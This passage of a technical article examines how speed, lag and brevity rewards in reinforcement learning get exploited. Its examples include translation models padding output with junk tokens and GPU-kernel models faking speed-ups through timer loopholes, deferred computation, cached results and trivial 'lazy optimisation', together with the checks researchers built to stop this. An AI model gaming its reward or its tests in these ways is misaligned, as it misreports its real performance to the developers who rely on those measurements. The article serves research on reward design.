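The version with the floor beat the fine-tuned model on scores that were not used to train it. BLEURT scores and GPT-4 ratings rose along with COMET, and professional interpreters who compared 100 Chinese-to-English translations preferred the new model's more often, so the improvement was not limited to the rewarded score.

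For English-to-Chinese news, the paper emphasises a gain of 1.13 COMET points with 6.17 less lag. This compares the new model at its fast setting with the fine-tuned model at its slow one. When both run at their fast settings, the COMET gain is larger, at 1.87 points (87.41 against 85.54), but the lag falls by only 0.59 (4.43 against 5.02).

The difference between AL and LAAL roughly shows how much a system benefits from the length of its output. On Chinese-to-English news at the fast setting, the fine-tuned model had an AL of 10.18 and a LAAL of 12.94, a difference of 2.76. For the model trained with the floor, the difference was only 0.63. So although the team rewarded AL, the finished model depended less on AL's weakness than the model they started with. Similarly, in one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model translated "who have been sentenced to do these very harsh sentences"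 twice, and the new model translated it once.

### Newer lag measures

Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Late Than Never*, tested how well the common formulas measure real delay. They defined *true latency* as the average time between the end of a source word and the appearance of its translation, using software to match the words. They then checked how often each formula ranked two systems in the same order of speed as true latency did, using research teams' entries in an annual speech translation competition. Over 4,900 pairs of systems, AL gave the same order 64% of the time, LAAL 67% and DAL 57%, when guessing would give about 50%.

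Most of the disagreement came from how researchers run the tests. They usually cut the speech into sentences beforehand. When a sentence ends, the test program signals the system to output the rest of the translation, which it does without further delay. In real use, the system would first have to detect that the sentence had ended. In these tests, systems with a lag of one to two seconds produced 41% of their words after the end of the sentence, and those with a lag of four to five seconds produced 72%.

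Some systems went much further and wrote a few words quickly, then waited for the sentence to end before translating the rest. Polák's team calls this a *degenerate simultaneous policy*. One such English-to-German system had an AL of 4.9 seconds, but a true latency of 0.9 seconds for the words it wrote while the speaker was still talking.

The team's new measure, YAAL ("Yet Another Average Lagging"), is LAAL restricted to words that the system writes before the source ends. It agreed with true latency for 98% of the pairs, but partly because the team also excluded words written after the source ends when calculating true latency. Once the team removed the degenerate systems, LAAL and YAAL both agreed with true latency for 99% of the pairs.

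YAAL would also be risky as a training reward. A system could write two words quickly, hold back the rest until the sentence ends, and still get an excellent score. Polák and colleagues therefore recommend also checking what share of its words a system writes before the sentence ends. A system with a 0.8-second lag on five-second sentences should write about 84% of its words by then. They class a system as degenerate if the actual share differs from the expected share by more than 20 percentage points.

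For long recordings, the researchers propose LongYAAL, which counts every word up to the end of the whole recording, so holding words back until the end of a sentence makes the score worse. It agreed with true latency for 94% of pairs, once software had matched the output to the reference sentences. When the team applied the older formulas to whole recordings without this matching, none agreed more than 65% of the time. Those formulas assume that speech runs at an even pace with no silences, which the researchers think stops being true over several minutes.

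YAAL keeps LAAL's length rule, so it has the same weakness to early junk. The junk policy from the ten-word example scores about −1.5. The agreement figures don't show this weakness because the team tested the measures on competition entries and left out those with severely garbled output. A measure can rank such entries almost perfectly and still fail once a model trains on it, because training can produce outputs that no competitor would have submitted.

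Ouyang and colleagues trained on LAAL and added rules to keep the model from exploiting it. They penalize skipped sentences and sentences that match nothing in the source, and the penalty includes a ten-second lag. A translation below a quality threshold earns no reward for being fast.

### Saying less or saying anything early

The two kinds of speed reward push the length of a translation in opposite directions. A policy can raise a duration score by saying less, as ByteDance's translator did. It can also improve a lag score by outputting anything early, regardless of content, and the translator in *SeqPO-SiMT*, trained without the floor, filled its output with extra tokens.

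The time reward and the lag score each detect some failures that the other misses. The 21 junk tokens would take about twice as long to say as a ten-word reference, so they would score badly on the time reward. But a lag score wouldn't detect the omissions that the time reward encouraged, because stopping after five words in the ten-word example leaves LAAL at 3. Both scores together can still miss a meaningless translation. If a policy writes nine junk tokens after the third source word and one more at the end, its output is as long as the reference and could take about as long to say. Its lag is −0.8 under both AL and LAAL, compared with 3 for the correct translation.

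## Why does training favour the easy term, and why does lowering its weight often fail?

The reward in *SeqPO-SiMT* counted quality twice as much as speed, yet without a floor on the lag score the model still learned to fill its translations with junk. When a policy exploits one term of a reward, an obvious response is to change the weights. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from *reasoning models*, which write out their working, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Long working is slow and expensive, so developers add a reward for keeping it short. On mathematics tasks, a program can check the answers, so it is possible to measure how much the brevity reward reduces accuracy.

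### A shortcut that pays at almost any weight

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time if it works the problem through and 20% of the time if it stops early. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and stopping early earns an extra $w$ for speed, whether or not the answer is correct. The average reward is 0.30 for working the problem through and $0.20 + w$ for stopping early, so stopping early has the higher average reward whenever $w$ is above 0.1.

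With a weight of 1, the average reward is 1.20 for stopping early and 0.30 for full working. Halving the weight lowers the reward for stopping early to 0.70, which is still far more than 0.30. In both cases, the policy learns to stop early and loses a third of its correct answers. A designer who tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 would see the same behaviour each time and might conclude that the weight has no effect. At 0.05, the policy would go back to full working.

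The threshold equals the drop in accuracy that the shortcut causes, so it differs between problems. If stopping early cut the success rate from 80% to 30%, the threshold would be 0.5. If a problem is so easy or so hard that extra working makes no difference, any positive weight favours stopping early. In tests on the Qwen3 family of open models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of the working affected accuracy mainly on problems the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The toy problem, at 30%, is in that range.

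The speed reward is also a more consistent signal than correctness. In a group of 16 answers to the toy problem, eight that stop early and eight with full working, the speed reward always favours the short answers. Correctness favours the long answers on average, but in 43% of such groups the short answers include at least as many correct ones by chance. Training has to average over many groups before the advantage of full working becomes clear, and the policy may have shortened its answers by then.

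### How normalising can cancel the weight

In some groups, GRPO removes the weight from the calculation altogether. The four-answer example below is original, although several papers describe the same effect. Every answer is wrong, and two of the four are short enough to earn the speed reward, so the rewards are $w, w, 0, 0$. Their mean is $w/2$ and their standard deviation is also $w/2$, which gives

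$$A_{\text{short}} = \frac{w - w/2}{w/2} = +1, \qquad A_{\text{long}} = \frac{0 - w/2}{w/2} = -1$$

The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive $w$, so a weight of 0.01 pushes the policy towards short wrong answers as hard as a weight of 1. The small constant that some programs add to the denominator matters only if the weight is also tiny.

One correct answer is enough for the weight to have an effect again. The table compares the all-wrong group with a group in which one of the long answers is correct.

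| Group | Answer | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Short, wrong | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| All wrong | Long, wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One correct | Long, correct | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.72 |
| One correct | Short, wrong | +0.58 | 0 | −0.49 |
| One correct | Long, wrong | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.74 |

In the group with a correct answer, lowering the weight has the intended effect, and at 0.1 training discourages the short wrong answers.

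How often the weight cancels depends on how hard the problem is. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being right, all 16 answers are wrong in 18.5% of groups. If the chance is one in fifty, all 16 are wrong in 72% of groups. When the answers in such a group are also all short or all long, there is no signal. In the toy problem, each answer has a 30% chance of being right, so only 0.3% of groups are all wrong and the weight rarely cancels. Halving the weight is useless there because the threshold is low.

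The weight also cancels when every answer is correct, because rewards of $1+w$, $1+w$, 1 and 1 normalise to the same four advantages for any $w > 0$. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) assumed that the rewards in an all-correct group are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the length penalty. The shortest answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, whatever $\alpha$ is. When they trained a model with this normalisation, its answers shortened quickly and its accuracy dropped sharply.

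Their own method doesn't divide by the standard deviation and penalises length only in correct answers. With it, larger penalties gave shorter answers and somewhat lower accuracy, so the weight controlled the trade-off as a designer would hope. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a 7-billion-parameter model cut its working on a standard mathematics test from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lost 1% in accuracy. Lowering a weight can therefore work, but the method differs from ordinary GRPO in two ways, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

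*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to groups in which every answer is wrong, so there are no correct answers to preserve when training pushes for brevity. *APR* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving uniform groups out of training.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analysed a different problem, which affects mixed groups. If a program adds two rewards and then normalises the sum, the reward that varies more dominates. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the final advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The researchers trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, rewarding BLEURT and a Japanese readability score, which varied more. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, a simplified English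 sentence, scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability.

That model's average BLEURT on the test set fell from 0.65 to 0.60 while its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, that figure was 68.8%. A lower weight on readability might have helped, since it would have reduced that reward's variation. But the right weight depends on how much each reward varies, which changes during training.

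### NVIDIA's test of reward weights

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested both separate normalisation and a range of weights. They start with a group of two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. An answer that beats the other on both rewards is therefore reinforced no more than one that beats it on only one.

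Their method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of problems. It applies any weight after normalising the reward, so the weight no longer cancels in a uniform group. In the four-answer example, the advantages before the batch rescaling are $+w, +w, -w, -w$.

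With equal weights, both methods still give each answer an advantage of zero when one is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong. According to the paper, GDPO can separate the answers in a three-answer version of this case, but in the paper's example the advantages for one reward are the opposite of those for the other, so each answer's total is zero.

The main experiment trained three open models for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for brevity if it was at most 4,000 tokens long, whether or not it was correct. With the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the brevity reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness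 began to fall again and its longest answers got longer.

The researchers then varied the brevity weight for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the correctness weight at 1. They also tried a *gated reward*, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. The table shows results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition. Each pair gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of answers longer than 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model's figures were 55.4 / 85.6.

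| Brevity weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Without the gate, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed answer length. Only 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of answers stayed within the limit. Accuracy changed a little more. Under GRPO, it rose by about a point with each reduction, and at 0.25 it had regained 3.1 of the 5.2 points lost. But the test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and a steady rise of this size could be due to chance.

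Lowering the weight worked no better under GDPO, where weights can't cancel, so cancellation is not the whole cause. Liu's team attributes the failure to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. The toy case shows how that could happen, since every weight in the sweep is above the toy case's threshold of 0.1. The brevity reward also gives nothing more once an answer is within 4,000 tokens, so a lower weight may only delay the policy in reaching that length, and 500 steps were probably enough to reach it anyway.

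The gate raises the weight above which stopping early wins. In the toy case, stopping early now earns $0.20(1 + w)$ on average, which beats 0.30 only if $w$ is above 0.5. Groups where every answer is wrong no longer push towards brevity, because all their answers earn zero. But with a weight of 1, stopping early still wins, earning 0.40. At that weight, the gated reward favours any shortcut that keeps more than half of the correct answers.

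In the experiment, gating let answers grow longer again. At full weight, gating raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's. It raised GRPO's from 50.2% to 53.3%, but GRPO's average over all five mathematics tests stayed at 68.3%. The researchers report that models respond more predictably to changes in weight when the reward is gated. The table supports this for GRPO, whose over-length answers increase with every reduction in weight. Under GDPO, most of the change comes between weights of 1 and 0.75.

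Most of the harm was on AIME, where the untrained model exceeded the limit most often. On the other four tests, ungated GRPO made the 7B model 0.5 to 3.4 points more accurate. Its average over all five tests therefore rose slightly, from 68.0% to 68.3%, which obscured the loss on AIME. Ungated GRPO also lowered AIME accuracy by 6.7 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and by 9.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

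Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which had worked well for Arora and Zanette. They trained the model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. Without the division, the model scored 0% on format over five runs, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

### Brevity rewards that kept accuracy, and some that destroyed it

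Several members of the same NVIDIA group had already shown in *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) that shorter answers need not be less accurate. They used no separate reward for brevity. An answer scored 1 if it was correct and finished within 4,000 tokens, and zero otherwise, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. DeepSeek-R1-7B's average answer on AIME shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while its accuracy went from 55.40% to 55.62%. Accuracy also rose on the other four tests.

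This rule did not work with ordinary GRPO. AIME accuracy kept falling as the answers got shorter. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero for about half the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit, and the model learned nothing from those problems. Later, all 16 answers were correct for about 40% of the problems in the batch. The researchers discarded both kinds of problem and drew new ones. They also normalised advantages across the whole batch and loosened a limit on how far each update can raise the probability of a word. That limit had mostly restricted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which a model uses when it starts to reconsider its working.

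With these changes in place, more elaborate length penalties only traded accuracy against length. *DLER* concludes that the training method matters more than the shape of the penalty. But a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, still fell from 66.40% to 63.54% on AIME, which the researchers attribute to public training problems that were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by merging the trained model with the original, which made answers somewhat longer.

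*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, also found no visible loss of quality. Its developers gave longer correct answers less weight when computing advantages, rather than adding a brevity reward. Rewards during training were similar to those in a run without this change, and the answers were much shorter.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the worst losses in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps. One version subtracted $0.3\,\ell/L$ from the reward for every answer, right or wrong, where $\ell$ is the length of its working and $L$ is the maximum of 8,192 tokens. The penalty could never exceed 0.3, so a correct answer always scored more than a wrong one. After 400 steps, the average answer on the MATH-500 test had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, and accuracy had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, answers averaged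 561 tokens and accuracy was 68.0%. On the 2025 AIME, the model went from solving 30% of the problems to solving none.

A low threshold does not fully explain this collapse. Applying the formula to the MATH-500 averages gives about 0.68 for the untrained model and about 0.66 for the collapsed one, so the policy lost more from lower accuracy than it gained from brevity. The comparison is rough because the training problems were different, but it suggests that normalisation had distorted the balance the designers chose.

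Lee and colleagues attribute collapses in accuracy to length penalties on wrong answers. They gave correct answers a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 and tried several weights for the length term on wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed at weights of 0.10, 0.05 and even 0.01. Without that term, one run ended at 84.4% accuracy but another fell to 59.6%, so the term can't be the only cause. The printed formula also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which would push wrong answers to become longer.

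A more likely cause is the bonus for short correct answers, which all these runs shared. The untrained model was right 88.8% of the time on MATH-500, so on similar training problems many groups would contain only correct answers, and in those groups only length determines the advantages. Normalisation also keeps the pressure from fading, because in a group of two correct answers the shorter gets +1 and the longer −1 even if they differ by one token. Lee's team proposes adjusting the weight during training, raising it slowly while accuracy holds and cutting it faster when accuracy drops. With this and two other changes, the model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with answers averaging 2,134 tokens.

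Rewarding brevity only in correct answers can also discourage good reasoning. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers and three wrong ones. Without a length penalty, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If the penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, the longest gets an advantage of −0.17, and training makes that correct answer less likely. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that this is hard to avoid when nearly every answer in a group is correct, because the advantages must sum to zero.

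The same problem occurs outside mathematics. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reasons about what a user wants and then proposes a search query. Its developers point out that short reasoning may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A fixed penalty on length treats the two alike. Under continued pressure to shorten its reasoning, and without a quality gate, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to base its queries on the input without reasoning first.

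### How mediocre answers can stall learning

In these examples, lowering the weight often left a short wrong answer with a smaller reward than any correct one. That removes the most obvious kind of hacking, but the policy can still get stuck. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort the errors in a proxy reward by their effect on training. They describe two harmful kinds:

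- A bad output gets a higher proxy reward than the best output. Training can then settle on the bad output, which is ordinary reward hacking.
- A bad output gets a middling proxy reward, above the policy's initial average but below the reward of the best output. If the policy starts out more likely to produce the bad output than the best one, learning can stall there.

Training stalls because a policy learns slowly from outputs it rarely produces. In a simple mathematical model of training, the network's internal score for an output rises at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the advantages are similar, at 1.82 and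 1.62. But the mediocre output's score rises about 90 times as fast, because that output is 100 times as common.

As the mediocre output takes over, the average reward climbs towards 0.8, and the best output's advantage shrinks towards 0.2. The best output has also become less probable by then. Shang's team proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, but simulations with sampled outputs showed the same trend.

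The toy problem fits this description. With a speed weight of 0.5, a short wrong answer earns 0.5, which is less than the 1 for a correct answer but more than the initial average of 0.30, so training reinforces it. If the weight were above 1, a short wrong answer would score more than a long correct one, which would be ordinary hacking. Halving the weight from 1.2 to 0.6, for example, can therefore turn hacking into stalling, and the designer may see little difference in the results.

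An error in the reward hardly matters if the wrong reward is below the policy's initial average or if the policy almost never produces the output. Errors can even help. In the example above, if the proxy gave the mediocre output −1 instead of 0.8, the policy would move directly to the best output. This is one way to understand why gates can work, since they are designed to undervalue an answer that is short but wrong.

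Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each instruction followed with one that gave 1 only for following both. When the model was initially much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, partial credit could make it learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the initial chances were similar, both rewards tended to work.

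With partial credit, the model sometimes learned both instructions quickly even when it started out better at one than the other. This included pairs it failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because that reward gives no signal until a sampled answer follows both instructions.

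## Where else do easy or early rewards displace the goal?

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) contrasts checkable rewards with rewards learned from human preferences, but points out that models can exploit loopholes in the checking too. Speeding up a computer program has a checkable reward, because a computer can run the new program, compare its results with the original's and time both. The reward doesn't depend on a neural network's estimate of quality, so the task looks safer for reinforcement learning than translating speech.

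Most of this research is about *kernels*, small programs that each perform one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Researchers usually test on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model gets a working program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and must write a faster version that gives the same results.

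### Programs that only looked fast

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on these tasks with GRPO. The reward was the speed-up, the original program's running time divided by the new program's. A program that took half as long scored 2, and one that gave wrong results scored 0.

In the team's first version, 82 of the 250 programs (33%) seemed faster than they were because of a flaw in the timer. A GPU can process several queues of instructions at once, but KernelBench's timer covered only the main one. The model learned to write programs that put work in extra queues, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still calculating. The measured overall speed-up was 18×, although the calculations were no faster.

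The model's programs exploited other weaknesses too:

- Some returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the checker read the result, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users spotted this one.
- Some made the problem smaller, for example by processing fewer inputs at a time.
- Some stored their results and returned an old one when a new input occupied the same place in memory. The correctness check should have caught this, but it allows small differences, and a few wrong results were close enough to pass.

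Systems that search for fast programs without training a model have the same problem. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that it said could make common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Within days, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels were bogus. Sakana confirmed that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases (statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company apologised and promised a revised paper.

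The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes a search that leaves the models' parameters unchanged. The search prompts existing models for many versions of a kernel, then includes some of the correct ones in the next prompt as examples, ordered from slowest to fastest. On 200 KernelBench tasks, the average speed-up was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when the team left out tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs had passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

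Many of these flaws were in the tasks rather than the timer. In some tasks the outputs were very small, and in others they barely changed between tests. If the right answers are all close to zero, a program that returns only zeros can pass a check that allows small errors. According to Lange and colleagues, the AI evaluation organisation METR had found problems in about 40 of the tasks.

This makes average speed-ups hard to interpret. After repairing its checks, Li's team reported an average speed-up of 3.12× over all 250 tasks, but a median of 1.42×. The largest speed-up was 120×, which alone adds almost 0.5 to the average. The median is therefore a better guide to what the model usually achieved.

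### How researchers repaired the checks

Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the timing exploit. They changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish, and checked that each program returned an ordinary result that already occupied memory. They also tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs, after finding that the five used in earlier work were too few. To reduce timing errors, they alternated runs of each program and the original for 30 minutes on a GPU running nothing else, and remeasured any speed-up above 3× on a second GPU.

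When the reward jumped, another model checked the program for exploits, with the three most similar known cases in its prompt. The team also limited each normalised reward to between −1.5 and 1.5 so that no single program could dominate an update. It chose 1.5 because a 1.5× speed-up is already a significant improvement, but normalised rewards are measured in standard deviations, so the speed-up at which the limit takes effect depends on the group of programs. If a group's average speed-up is 1, the limit takes effect at 1.15× when the standard deviation is 0.1 and at 4× when it is 2.

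Sakana's new test program varies the inputs and starting values, and it times each kernel in several ways. The company also uses language models to screen kernels before running them. This screening was 73% to 82% accurate on sets of 30 kernels, which is good enough to save computing time but not to replace the tests.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* fixed some of the tasks and added guidance for ruling out physically impossible speeds. For example, a GPU that can read 2 terabytes a second needs at least 5 milliseconds to read 10 gigabytes. If a program has to read that much data and seems to finish in 1 millisecond, you can tell the measurement is wrong without knowing how the exploit works.

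Exploits in published kernels can also mislead later researchers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had to check the supposedly correct kernels from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that gamed the test, until they found one they could accept.

However, strict checks don't make a model good at the task. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a reward that always gives a correct program at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.45, regardless of speed. The researchers trained a model to edit existing kernels under this reward, but none of its 320 edits produced a kernel that was both correct and faster. 208 edits could not be applied because the model failed to reproduce the lines to be changed. Another 23 failed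 to run, 37 gave wrong results, which the checks caught, and 52 passed every check but were no faster.

### Correct programs that barely help

A model can also earn a good reward for a correct program that does almost nothing useful. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained models to write kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, and used the reward

$$R = C + C \cdot \min\left(\frac{t_{\text{original}}}{t_{\text{new}}},\ 3\right)$$

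Here $C$ is 1 if the results are correct and 0 otherwise, so a fast but wrong program gets no reward. The cap of 3 limits the effect of timing errors, and *AMDKernelVault* (2026) limits its speed reward for the same reason.

Some programs still exploited this reward by including a Triton kernel that never ran or by skipping the real calculation in one of their modes. The team therefore recorded which kernels ran and marked a program as wrong if none did. Without this check, training stopped making progress after about 50 steps. With it, the share of the larger model's programs that exploited the reward fell from about 20% to 3% during training.

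The models then found an easier way to pass the check, which the team calls *lazy optimisation*. They rewrote one trivial step as a Triton kernel and left the rest of the program to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Such a program is correct and about as fast as the original, so it earns a reward of about 2, while a program that is 1.2 times as fast earns 2.2. Shang and colleagues found that middling rewards like this can stall learning. During training, the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the original kept rising, but the share that was at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps.

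To encourage more useful work, Liu and colleagues added a reward for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels, and they excluded programs from training if this share was below 30%. With these changes and a fix for unstable training, 20.0% of the smaller model's programs on KernelBench's middle level achieved a speedup of at least 1.2 times, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

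The new reward also has a loophole. If the original program takes 10 milliseconds, rewriting a trivial step leaves the time unchanged and earns $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. Rewriting almost everything badly, so that the program takes 20 milliseconds and spends 90% of that time in the new kernels, earns $1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4$. Liu's team argues that the speed term dominates because the share of time in new kernels can't exceed 1, but here the slower program earns more. The increase in faster programs suggests that the models did not settle on this exploit.

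The choice of baseline matters at least as much. PyTorch has a built-in compiler that can speed up the original program automatically. Of the larger model's middle-level programs, 25.6% were at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled version. Much of the first figure therefore reflects speedups that a developer could get from a standard tool.

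### A reward for replying promptly

A spoken assistant has to decide when to talk, much as a live translator does. Some newer models can listen and speak at the same time. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, wanted such a model, Moshi, to reply promptly without interrupting. Their reward multiplies two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{int}} \cdot R_{\text{re}}$$

The interruption score $R_{\text{int}}$ is the share of the model's utterances that overlap with the user's speech for no more than one second. The response score $R_{\text{re}}$ is the share that begin within one second of the end of the user's latest stretch of speech. Neither score depends on what the model says.

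When the team trained Moshi with ordinary GRPO, the total reward rose but the interruption score fell. This can happen even when the scores are multiplied together. For example, if 80% of utterances avoid interrupting and 50% are prompt, the reward is 0.40. If the model starts responding sooner and the figures change to 60% and 90%, the reward rises to 0.54.

The response score probably also encouraged the model to speak during pauses. That score treats a pause for thought like the end of a turn, so a model that speaks during the pause gets full credit for responding promptly. If the user resumes and their speech overlaps with the model's for less than a second, the interruption score doesn't fall either.

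The table compares the original model with the results of ordinary GRPO and of ASPIRin, the team's method. In the first three rows, lower is better because the model should let the user keep speaking.

| Test | Original Moshi | Ordinary GRPO | ASPIRin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a pause, synthetic speech | 47% | 64% | 48% |
| Takes over during a pause, recorded conversations | 50% | 70% | 49% |
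| Takes over when an "uh-huh" would do | 44% | 71% | 36% |
| Delay in replying after the user interrupts | 1.16 s | 0.61 s | 0.99 s |
| GPT-4o's rating of that reply, out of 5 | 3.89 | 3.25 | 3.73 |

Training with ordinary GRPO almost halved the model's delay after an interruption, but the model took over the conversation far more often when it should have waited, and its replies got worse. In one test, the user suggested talking about exercise routines, and the model rambled about a friend's dog, repeatedly saying "you know".

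The replies got worse because GRPO reinforces every word in a high-scoring output, even when the reward concerns only timing. Two of the team's settings probably made them worse still. The team compared only two outputs at a time, which lets normalisation magnify tiny differences in reward, and it gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

ASPIRin uses the same reward but trains only the choice between speaking and staying silent. At each moment, the network scores every possible word, and the method adds up these scores to get one score for speaking. Raising this total raises every word's score by the same amount, which makes speech more likely without favouring any word. The choice of when to speak isn't perfectly separated from the choice of words, because all the words share the network's parameters. Still, 5.4% of two-word sequences in ASPIRin's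 output were repeats, compared with 11.7% under ordinary GRPO.

Since the two versions had the same reward, this is good evidence that letting a timing reward change the words harmed the content. ASPIRin's improvement over the original model is less impressive. It was better at leaving room for acknowledgements and replied slightly sooner after interruptions, but it handled pauses about equally well and its replies got a slightly lower rating.

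### Silences that came from the training data

Speaking early can make speech worse even when no reward is involved. *NaturalFlow* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied Hibiki, a live translation model trained on French speech paired with English translations. To decide when each English word should come, the people who prepared this data gave a translation model more and more of the French and looked for the point where the next English word suddenly became much more probable. Hibiki learned to say each word just after that point, as soon as it had heard enough French to predict the word with confidence.

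The resulting speech came in short bursts with silences between them, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the timing of the training examples. The examples were timed for early speech without regard to how it would sound, and Hibiki learned to imitate them. This is not reward hacking, because Hibiki received no reward for speaking early.

The problem was worse on one set of long recordings than on TED talks. On the long recordings, silence took up 17% of Hibiki's output and 8% of the original French. On the TED talks, the figures were 26% and 23%. Pauses matter to listeners, and Lee's team cites studies of human interpreting in which they judged halting speech to be less accurate even when the content was the same.

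The team then tried to reduce the silences by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This stage had an easy target to exploit. The researchers generated 32 translations of each French recording and measured the silence and BLEU score of each. In a simple version of the method, the preferred translation had to be among the 20% with the least silence and have an above-average BLEU score.

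This version removed almost all the silence, but its BLEU score on TED talks was 1.4, compared with 32.9 for Hibiki. The model had learned to talk without stopping and so fast that nobody could understand it. The minimum BLEU score applied only to examples generated before training, so it couldn't penalise the fast speech that appeared later, which was probably worse than anything in those examples.

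The finished system treats the translations with the least silence as bad examples and takes its preferred ones from the next 20%. On TED talks, silence fell from 26% to 21%, and BLEU rose slightly to 33.3. On short recordings, BLEU fell from 30.3 to 25.3. Lee's team calls this gap moderate, but it is a substantial loss. Human judges preferred the new speech in 55% of comparisons and Hibiki's in 34%. But they judged how natural and fluent the speech sounded, on recordings where Hibiki had been especially halting, so their preference doesn't show that the new translations were as accurate.

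### Ratings from people who don't yet know the outcome

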